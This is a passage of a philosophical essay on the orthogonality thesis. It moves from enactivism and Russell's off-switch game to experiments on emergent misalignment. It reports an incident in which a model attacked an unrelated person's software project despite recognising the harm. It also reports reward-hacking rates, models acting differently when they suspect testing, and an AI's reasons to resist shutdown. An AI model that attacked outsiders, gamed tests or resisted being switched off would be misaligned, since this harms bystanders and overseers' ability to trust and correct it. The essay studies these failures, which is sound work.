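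Enactivists also doubt that we could replace one goal in a mind and leave the rest intact, as Armstrong imagined doing with the charity worker. The bacterium partly supports this doubt. Its receptors, enzymes and behavior have evolved together to suit the chemicals it lives on, and it would not thrive if we made it seek something it could not use. But this shows only that replacing a goal would be difficult. An equally capable cell might evolve to live on something else, as many have.

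One form of enactivism conflicts with the thesis. If Jaeger and colleagues are right that only self-maintaining beings can judge relevance for themselves, and if high intelligence requires this ability, then every highly intelligent agent must care about its own survival. This conclusion depends on the disputed premises about what algorithms can do.

Even this would connect intelligence only to a concern for survival, not to kindness or good judgement about what else to want. A superintelligence could value its own existence and otherwise want only to make paperclips. It would then have reason to stop people from switching it off, both to survive and to keep making paperclips.

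## The instruction to solve climate change

Enactivists say that a living thing finds its own problems, whereas a machine has to get them from somebody else. Melanie Mitchell's *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of how badly this could go. People give a superintelligent climate control system the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and its solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

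In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly what he asked for. His food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he starved. Russell also mentions Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who tells a broom to fetch water without saying how much and doesn't know how to make it stop.

Adding conditions to the instruction rules out only the disasters that somebody has already thought of. If we tell the system to restore carbon dioxide levels without killing anyone, it might make everyone infertile. If we forbid that too, it might confine us all to our homes for a century. The philosopher Michael Cannon, Müller's co-author, points out in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that people want powerful AI partly because it may find solutions that would never occur to them.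 We therefore can't expect to list all the bad solutions beforehand.

### Taking the problem as given

Cannon traces the trouble to what designers mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter, like Bostrom, define it by how well an agent reaches its goals, and don't include working out what the goal should be. Cannon writes that such definitions "assume the identity of the problem".

Thinking of intelligence as problem-solving affects how designers think about value alignment, the task of making an AI's values fit human ones. If a very intelligent machine produces a terrible result, someone who holds this view will probably conclude that the machine solved the wrong problem because it was badly stated, and that the remedy is to state it better. In Cannon's view, existing approaches to alignment are mostly searches for the right statement of the objective.

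Cannon admits to having largely stipulated that these approaches share one idea of intelligence, and offers the argument as an explanation, not a proof. The connection does seem loose, since a designer could accept Bostrom's definition and still think that the way to give a machine good goals is to bring it up well, much as we would a child.

Cannon's complaint also raises the question of whether the definition is too narrow. Russell defends the orthogonality thesis in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* with the example of a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. This is convincing as long as the passenger gives an exact address. But if she asks for "the airport" in a city with two, and the car takes her to the wrong one although it has her flight number, she will reasonably call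 it stupid. A good driver has to interpret instructions, but it doesn't follow that it also has to ask whether the journey is worth making.

### Making AI more like us

Cannon's alternative starts from the enactivist idea that what matters to an organism depends on what it needs to keep itself in existence. It has two steps:

- What a being values depends on what is relevant to it, and what is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
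- Beings of a similar kind will therefore have similar values. So if AI were similar to us, it would share our values.

Cannon concludes that we should make AI as much like us as possible. People who set out to solve climate change see it as a problem because of what it does to people, so they do not consider killing everyone and need no rule against it. An AI that was enough like us would see the problem the same way, and nobody would have to add that it should leave us alive.

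Cannon suggests that for the resemblance to be close enough, the AI should have a body in a particular place, live in social and natural surroundings, extend its abilities with tools as we do with phones, and be precarious in the way living things are. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic and argues that fully general intelligence will require a body anyway. Cruz expects embodied AI to share the foundations of our morality, such as sociality and the recognition that some resources are shared, and thinks worries about alignment are overstated.

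Cannon is more cautious, and admits that similarity guarantees nothing. Humans are very similar to one another, but they have built nuclear weapons and threaten each other with them.

This admission points to a gap in the second step. The size of a tomato depends on its variety, but two plants of the same variety will produce tomatoes of different sizes if only one gets enough water. Values could likewise depend both on what kind of being someone is and on much else, such as upbringing. The first step shows only that the kind of being matters, while the second holds only if it matters so much that similar beings will agree.

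Beings that agree about what is relevant can still be enemies, like two people in a desert with only one bottle of water. An AI whose existence was as precarious as ours would also have its own reason to resist being switched off, and a designer could not remove that reason by giving the AI a different task.

Cannon also recognizes that AI could lose its advantages by being similar to us. Machines appeal to us partly because they never tire. The more closely an AI resembled us, the fewer things it might be able to do that we cannot. But Cannon thinks this trade-off is useful because it forces us to ask what we want from AI.

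The proposal is a weak objection to the orthogonality thesis. If an AI has to resemble us to share our values, then an AI that does not resemble us might be very intelligent without sharing them. An enactivist can avoid this conclusion only by denying that such an AI would be intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

### A machine that is unsure what we want

Russell agrees that it is a mistake to give a powerful machine a fixed objective. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he argues that our objectives are in us and not in the machines, so a machine that works for us has to be uncertain about what they are. Cannon quotes the three principles for such machines from Russell's book. In slightly different words, they are:

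- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

"Behaviour" includes what people ask for, what they choose, what they leave alone and what they build. An AI system of this kind, told to restore carbon dioxide levels, would treat the instruction as evidence about what people want and weigh it with other evidence. For example, people also build hospitals and lifeboats, which suggests that they want to stay alive.

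*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows when a machine like this would let people stop it. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose an AI system instructed to solve climate change could remove a lot of carbon dioxide by adding iron to the sea to make algae grow, but this would ruin some fisheries. The system assigns a probability of 0.8 that people would accept the loss, in which case the plan is worth +10 to them, and 0.2 that they care so much about the fisheries that the plan is worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

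Now suppose that the system can ask people first, and that the delay reduces the value of the result by 1. If people allow the plan only when it is good for them, the expected value of asking is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7. The system should therefore ask, even without a special rule about obedience, because asking avoids an expected loss of 4 and the delay loses only 1. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would have no reason to ask, because acting at once would be worth 10 and asking would be worth 9.

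Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that asking the person takes no time or effort. Under that assumption, they prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse than acting at once, and is better when the machine is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

Real people make mistakes, however. If the person in our example gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 7 − 12*e*. That is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.25, so a machine that expected us to be wrong 30 per cent of the time would go ahead without us. Sometimes we would want this. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that underestimated our judgement would also have a reason to ignore us, and one with far too little confidence in its own estimates would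 be of little use.

The game also assumes that the machine can learn about our preferences only from whether we switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself what to do.

Within these limits, interpreting an assigned goal is an ordinary problem. The machine works out what people want the same way it works out what a volcano will do, by comparing hypotheses with evidence. This is a good reply to Cannon's complaint about problem-solving definitions, because finding out what the problem is can itself be a problem that the machine solves.

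Learning what people want is hard, though. Russell notes that a machine that assumed people always act on their preferences might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine could gradually shift them to make them easier to satisfy. For example, it might be easier for a system told to solve climate change to persuade people to enjoy the heat.

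### The objectives a machine can represent

Cannon replies that Russell has only moved the specification up a level, from "restore carbon dioxide levels" to "find out what people want and do it". Designers still have to state an objective, and the machine still takes it as given. Uncertainty will make the machine cautious, but does not guarantee that it will ever understand us better.

Telling a machine to do what we would want, instead of giving it a specific goal, helps somewhat. If the sorcerer's apprentice had been able to tell the broom to do whatever he would want, the house would have stayed dry. Designers who followed Cannon's advice would need a specification too, because they would have to say which human features to copy. A more serious doubt is whether the machine will come to understand us, because it can learn only objectives that it can represent.

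AIXI can start with a hypothesis for every environment that a computer could simulate, but a real machine has a limited list, and no evidence will raise the probability of a hypothesis missing from it. Suppose the system told to solve climate change considers only two possibilities, that people want carbon dioxide reduced as cheaply as possible or as fast as possible. If parents protest because fumes from one of its plants are making their children ill, the system may conclude that they think the plant is too expensive.

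*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with a real robot arm that carries a cup across a table. A woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot can represent distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot learns to carry the cup closer to the table. Being uncertain does not help the robot, because it only compares its hypotheses with each other and does not check whether any of them is right.

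Bobu and colleagues found a partial solution. Their robot compares each push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. If the woman had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down. A sideways push would waste effort, so the robot infers that she was probably correcting something outside its model, and it changes its objective very little. In a test with 12 people, this method reduced mistaken learning and did no detectable harm when the model included the feature that people were correcting. But the robot still couldn't tell what people wanted when that feature was missing from its model.

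In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a machine that infers from a person's orders what the person wants, then decides whether to obey. If its model left out features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a machine that obeyed every order. It still did better than the obedient machine when its model included irrelevant features. This suggests giving machines a long list of possible objectives. However, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that when the list is long, something on it will nearly always fit what a person does. The machine may then treat a slightly poor fit as human clumsiness and fail to detect that the true objective is missing.

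An enactivist might say that AI has to share our way of life because no list will ever be complete. But people's concepts are limited too, and people get new ones partly by talking to each other. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* argues that robust alignment requires communication in language. A language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing has no body, yet it can represent far more objectives than a robot arm can.

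Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, agree with Cannon that designers cannot anticipate everything that will be relevant, partly because the world keeps changing. A system that filters out misinformation, for example, will make mistakes when scientists change their minds. They propose letting people contest what a system does throughout its life, so that designers learn what they have overlooked. The parents at the gates of the plant could then explain the problem themselves. This requires a machine that accepts correction, which Russell's design tries to provide.

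Russell's machine still does not reflect on its final goal. It may revise its beliefs about our preferences without evaluating whether those preferences are worth satisfying. Many people would welcome that, but it means the design includes only some of what critics of the orthogonality thesis think intelligence requires.

### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

The story about the climate system has two readings. In one, the system does not realise that its makers want to stay alive. In the other, it knows this, as the paperclip maximiser does, but cares only about carbon dioxide. Cannon says that a machine that solves the wrong problem has not properly understood the problem, which fits only the first reading. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god who grants the wish knows it is a bad one and is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better.

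In the iron example, suppose a second system has the same beliefs about people as the first, including a 0.2 probability that they would hate to lose the fisheries, but values only removing carbon dioxide. The plan removes the same amount whatever people think of it, so acting at once is worth 10. If the system asks, there is a 0.2 probability that people will refuse, and asking itself subtracts 1, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The system therefore acts at once. It understands us as well as the first system does, and more information about our wishes would not make it more considerate.

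The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the story is incoherent. In a passage that Russell quotes, Brooks says that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answers that the machine may well understand those problems, but they are "none of its concern" because they are not part of its goal. Nate Soares made a similar point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about us, we tend to die as a side effect.

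Brooks seems to be right about understanding, since a machine that had not noticed that we wanted to live could hardly predict how we would resist. So it is hard to believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone through a misunderstanding. But Russell needs only the second reading, and Brooks does not rule it out.

A critic could still argue that if the machine knows what we mean, designers could make it do what we mean by connecting its goal to that knowledge. Whether this is easy depends on how the machine gets its goal. If programmers write in a target for carbon dioxide before the machine understands anything, its later understanding will not change the target, but if they can give it the goal of doing what people mean, it will serve us better as it learns more. The disagreement is then about engineering, and both sides can use Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

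Mitchell's deeper objection is that nobody will be able to insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine, because human intelligence is closely tied to our emotions, desires and sense of self. She expects a machine's objectives to develop with the rest of its intelligence as it lives in human society. She thinks general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgement, which would restrain the machine. She says she cannot prove that intelligence is inseparable from the rest of our psychology.

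If Mitchell is right, nobody will ever build the climate system in Russell's example. But her argument treats common sense and social judgement as if they came with good values. A swindler may have plenty of common sense and better social judgement than his victims, and both help him to swindle people. He acquired these abilities by growing up in the same society as his victims. Mitchell would have to explain why a machine could not acquire them in the same way and use them to meet its carbon dioxide target.

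## Language models: do values and ability vary separately?

Mitchell expected machines to pick up values along with the rest of their intelligence by living in human society. Language models similarly get most of their knowledge from human writing. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that they absorb human values in the same process, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them.

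His argument starts from the frame problem, which Dennett's robots failed to solve. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and has to write a 500-word answer. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so there are 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible answers. No computer could work out how useful each one would be, even if it used every particle in the universe.

A language model learns from billions of documents how texts usually continue. To write, it estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one of the likelier words, and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, writing 500 words takes 500 × 10,000 = 5 million estimates, which a computer can easily make.

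According to Heylighen, the estimates depend on what authors write, which is mostly what their readers will accept. Someone who writes about paying off a debt, for example, will usually recommend spending less or finding a second job, and rarely fraud. A model that learns to continue such texts therefore learns both what works and what people approve of. If the prompt is "Killing innocent people is", it may well continue with "morally wrong", but it will almost certainly not continue with "a type of motor sport". Developers strengthen this tendency by training the model to give answers that people rate highly.

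Heylighen concludes that a language model has no separate store of values that someone could replace without changing its knowledge. He imagines asking a very intelligent model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. It might investigate new molecular techniques, including some that could turn living tissue into paperclips, but he says the probability that it would propose using people is zero, unless it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

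A developer could try to make the model care only about paperclips. Heylighen thinks this would bring back the frame problem, because the model would have to consider everything that could get in its way, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds. It would also have to check how its precautions affected each other. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but creates a risk of rust. He expects the machine to be less creative and less intelligent as a result, even at making paperclips.

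### A sense of relevance and a sense of decency

Heylighen uses "values" for all systematic preferences, including preferences for what is useful, correct or relevant. In this broad sense he is probably right that intelligence needs values, because a mind that cannot examine everything needs some learned sense of what is promising. But AlphaZero has such a sense, and it learned to look only for good results in its games. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to prioritise rust over nesting birds because rust stops more factories, without caring about anything but paperclips.

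Human writing also includes crime novels, propaganda and online abuse. To continue a thriller well, a model has to predict what the murderer will say next. So training on text teaches a model to imitate many sorts of people, and the prompt and later training largely determine which sort it imitates.

Heylighen accepts part of this. He says users can sometimes get around a model's ethical training, and a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects better training to prevent such obvious wrongs. But decent advisers do not recommend blackmail, so if a model might plan it, the habit of writing plausible text is a weaker safeguard than the paperclip example suggests.

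### Training on insecure code

Experiments can test whether a model's values can change while its abilities stay the same. The best-known ones use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming.

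In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that was presented as educational. In the educational version, the model was still trained to write flawed code, but as something useful to the user rather than by secretly adding a flaw. This suggests the change came from what the examples implied about the assistant's attitude to the user, not from the skill of writing bad code.

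In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

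After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers had this sort of effect whatever the subject, unlike training on correct answers. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed in the same way, so the bad examples were not just undoing safety training.

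The researchers also used reinforcement learning on a different model, rewarding it when its own answers were wrong instead of showing it bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already contained. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

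How often a model misbehaves depends on how the experiment is set up. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. Each model was asked 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times each, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned, respectively. But when *Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same three kinds of bad advice to fine-tune two small models, only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18 per cent. The training data also included ordinary chat, which seems to have suppressed the effect.

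These experiments partly support Heylighen. Training a model on bad advice about cars changes more than its advice about cars, which we wouldn't expect if its values were independent of one another. The change may spread because the model has learned from human writing that people who mislead others about one thing are often untrustworthy about other things. Its values seem to be tied to its knowledge of people, but that knowledge lets it imitate a bad character as well as a good one.

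The evidence about ability is less direct. Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent replies with new ones, and in the reinforcement learning experiments they used only versions of the model that gave incoherent replies less than 5 per cent of the time. The misaligned models could therefore still write coherently, but they may have become worse at other tasks, such as mathematics. A better test would compare their scores on difficult tasks before and after fine-tuning.

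The misalignment caused by training on insecure code was also easy to reverse, since further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove it. That is far too few to teach a model from scratch what a good answer looks like, so the model had presumably kept most of its knowledge. It seems that a fairly small amount of training can greatly change how a model behaves without much loss of knowledge.

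### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A model can also give good answers about right and wrong but act badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a serious case in July 2026 while testing how well AI models can break into computer systems. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. AISI (2026) says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. AISI had given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off.

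AISI's researchers then replayed the episode in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain that models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model carry on with its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

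With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

So an order had a large but unreliable effect, while information about who would suffer had none. We would expect this from a machine that understands people's interests but doesn't take them into account, like the second climate system in the iron example.

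Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked about it but did not consider it while trying to finish a difficult task. The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the model may not have thought about anyone being hurt in the runs where it attacked. Across the models that AISI tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

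That would be a failure to judge relevance as well as a failure of concern, and Heylighen could say it shows how closely the two are connected. If other people's safety really mattered to a model, it would presumably notice threats to that safety without a reminder. But the connection does not help his argument much, because Mythos 5 was very capable despite the failure.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the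 task. Mythos 5 argued this way more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of general ability does not explain it.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. It was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

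AISI also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

A model that is willing to attack may still have a low attack rate because it cannot find a way, so a low rate is not always a sign of good values. If a model is willing in half of all cases but can find a way in only a tenth of those, it will attack 5 per cent of the time. If its successor is just as willing but can find a way in nine tenths of those cases, the rate will be 45 per cent, although its values are the same. GPT-5.5 may be a real example, since its reasoning when it held back was mostly about practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its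 task.

Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in only 0.3 per cent of runs, and the difference between it and its predecessor, Mythos 5, looks like good evidence that developers can change a model's conduct without making it less capable. However, Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that AISI was testing their values, and they may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, concluded in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had believed they were real.

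All these tests involved breaking into computers, so models might behave differently in other work. Still, the central finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning what people approve of is enough to make a model act on it, because Mythos 5 had learned it well enough to give the right answer when asked.

### Cheating and ability

Attacks on outsiders are extreme, and AI models take forbidden shortcuts much more often. Using a forbidden shortcut to earn a good score without doing the task is called reward hacking. For example, an agent assigned to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair.

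The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to compare models on cheating and other risks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

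All these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of disapproval of cheating. The large differences in their cheating rates suggest that this isn't enough to determine a model's values. But the figures do not show that values vary independently of ability, because the models differ in ability as well as training. The models with the lowest cheating rates are among the most capable. An agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat, but a more capable agent can also find more ways to cheat. To separate these effects, we would need to compare models of equal ability with different training, or the same model before and after a change in its training.

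Another test gave similar results at the extremes. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating, at 11 per cent, and Grok had the highest, at 78 per cent. The difference between 4.1 and 11 per cent for Opus 5.5 shows that a model's cheating rate depends on the situations tested. Even a short instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes makes a model cheat less.

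AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked for a link between cheating and ability. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on three successive OpenAI models, each tested 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly influence cheating. This fits the orthogonality thesis better than the idea that intelligence brings good values with it, although a few models from a few companies cannot establish a general rule.

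When the researchers asked these models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of them may have misunderstood the rules. If so, they failed to interpret the task correctly.

Heylighen describes a model that learns from text and from people's ratings. He gives little attention to another likely cause of cheating, reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Developers now use this method too. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that such training may teach a model to pass the check without doing the task. A model can learn this shortcut even if no human author approves of it.

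Heylighen predicts that pressure to maximise a single measure will encourage a model to look for loopholes, and the cheating rates fit this. He also expects such pressure to make a model less intelligent, but according to IT Brew, many of AI's gains in reasoning have come from this kind of training. Developers combine it with other training, so they have not built the obsessive machine he imagines. Still, the results suggest that a fairly narrow reward can make a model more capable and also teach it to ignore what people want.

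### Values in larger models

Even if present models show no clear trend in cheating, values might become more consistent, or more similar across models, as models grow. Heylighen is optimistic, citing studies by Takemoto and by Tanmay and colleagues as evidence that models become better at moral reasoning as they become better at reasoning in general.

This would help people who want advice about a moral dilemma, but it concerns what a model can work out, not how it acts. Dung's hypothetical superintelligence, which writes excellent ethics papers but has no desire to act on them, would do very well on such a test.

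Researchers also give models questionnaires designed for people and treat the answers as a profile of the model's character. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) shows why this can mislead, using tests of personality and attitudes to risk on 56 models. A good questionnaire includes opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person will agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a model may tend to agree with everything.

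The two tendencies are easy to separate. Suppose the answers run from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), so the midpoint is 3. F is the average answer to statements like the first, and R is the average answer to statements like the second. Then:

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A person who averages 4 on the first kind of statement and 2 on the second has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0, so they are somewhat anxious. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. It tends to agree with both kinds of statement, and its answers give no sign that it is either anxious or calm. If the questionnaire had contained only statements of the first kind, the model would have looked exactly as anxious as the person.

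Meyer and colleagues found that this sort of bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models on a standard personality test, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same answer to every statement. Among open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the bias was only slightly smaller in larger models, and the trend was not statistically significant. Proprietary models, which were the most capable in the study, were less biased but still showed some bias.

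The study was about personality and risk, so it does not show whether moral values change with scale. But it gives reason to distrust questionnaire-based claims that larger models have more consistent values. A larger model might seem to have a more stable character only because it no longer agrees with every statement. Two models might also seem to share a value when both just tend to choose the higher number. Tests of behaviour avoid this problem, but models also get better at recognising tests as they improve.

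### Present training and possible minds

Heylighen's case is strongest as a claim about what training tends to produce. A model that learns from human writing will usually know what people care about and, unless something interferes, write as if it cared too. Even in the experiments with bad medical, financial and sports advice, most of the answers were not misaligned. An AI that has learned from people is therefore much less likely to want only paperclips than one might guess from the range of possible goals.

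None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, because a fact about how today's models learn cannot show that such an agent is impossible. Heylighen makes a stronger claim, that any intelligence with separate values would run into the frame problem. If true, that would count against the thesis, but it relies on inferring that an agent needs humane values because it needs some sense of relevance.

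The experiments give the thesis only limited support. They suggest that models with similar ability can behave quite differently, at least among present models. They do not show that a language model or a superintelligence could have almost any goal. The misaligned models resembled familiar human villains, who are much less strange than a mind devoted to paperclips would be. We would expect this resemblance if the models had learned their bad values from us too.

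It is also unclear whether these models have final goals. Heylighen says that they have "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values", because their goals come from users and they have no drive to preserve themselves. If so, Mythos 5's attack is evidence of its habits on difficult tasks rather than of anything it wanted for its own sake, though the maintainer would have had little reason to care about the difference.

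Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves without human help. If the copies varied and competed for electricity, those best at spreading would become more common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. He thinks these agents could evolve inherent values that conflict with ours, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous than an ordinary computer virus.

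## Art students and research agents: choosing a problem and solving one

The language models in those tests all worked on assigned tasks, so we can learn little from their results about whether they could have picked a good task themselves. Critics of Bostrom's definition think that picking good problems is an important part of intelligence, and that we will overlook it if we measure only success at assigned problems. One way to test this is to measure the two abilities separately and see whether people or machines can be good at one and bad at the other.

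### The still-life experiment

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried something like this in the 1960s with 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each student chose some objects from a collection on a table, arranged them on another table and drew a still life. *The Creative Vision* (Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, 1976) gives the full account.

Some students quickly settled on an arrangement of objects and spent the rest of the hour drawing it. Others were still moving things around after 50 minutes and finished in a panic, according to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting*. The psychologists called the quick approach problem-solving and the slow one problem-finding. They scored problem-finding by how many objects a student handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were.

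According to HKU's *Problem finding in art*, an account from a Dutch arts university, five professors then judged the drawings without seeing the artists' names. They found the problem-finders' work more original, but not clearly better crafted. This suggests that deciding what to draw and drawing it well are at least partly different skills.

The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* recounts that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after they graduated. Eight of the 11 with the lowest problem-finding scores had given up art. The students with the highest scores were still painting.

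These are small numbers. HKU says that about half the students gave up art. If that was true of the 27, five or six of the other 16 gave up too. If problem-finding had no connection with careers, at least eight of the lowest 11 would still give up by chance about 4 to 8 per cent of the time. The result is suggestive, but we would want to see it repeated in a larger group.

There are other explanations. A student who spends 50 minutes on a few objects may care more about art than one who wants to get the drawing over with, and that would also make him more likely to keep painting. Fashion may also have played a part, since dealers and professors who prized originality would have rewarded the same students.

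Giving up art also may not have been a failure. A student might have decided, on reflection, that painting was not worth a life's effort. Critics of the orthogonality thesis regard such reflection on a final goal as a sign of intelligence, but he would count as a failure in the study.

The main difficulty in telling whether choosing a problem and solving it are separate abilities is that every student drew his own arrangement. A striking drawing might result from the choice of objects, how they were drawn, or both. The craftsmanship ratings help a little, but a better experiment would also have had students draw each other's arrangements. If one student's arrangements led to original drawings whoever drew them, we could credit him with choosing well.

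Comparing problem-finding with intelligence test scores would not have settled the matter either. All the students had chosen art and got into the same school, so their test scores probably varied less than those of the general population. In such a group, two abilities can look unrelated even if they are correlated in the general population, much as height seems to matter little among professional basketball players.

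HKU reports that Moore (1985) found similar results with middle-school pupils who were writing instead of drawing. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies from 1960 to 2015, with 6,649 participants from childhood to adulthood, to estimate how closely problem-finding and creativity are related. Even if the two are closely related, good problem-finders may not be good at solving problems that other people set. Some of the relation might also come from similarities between the tests, since a person who can quickly list many problems can probably list many ideas too.

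### Proofs of other people's conjectures

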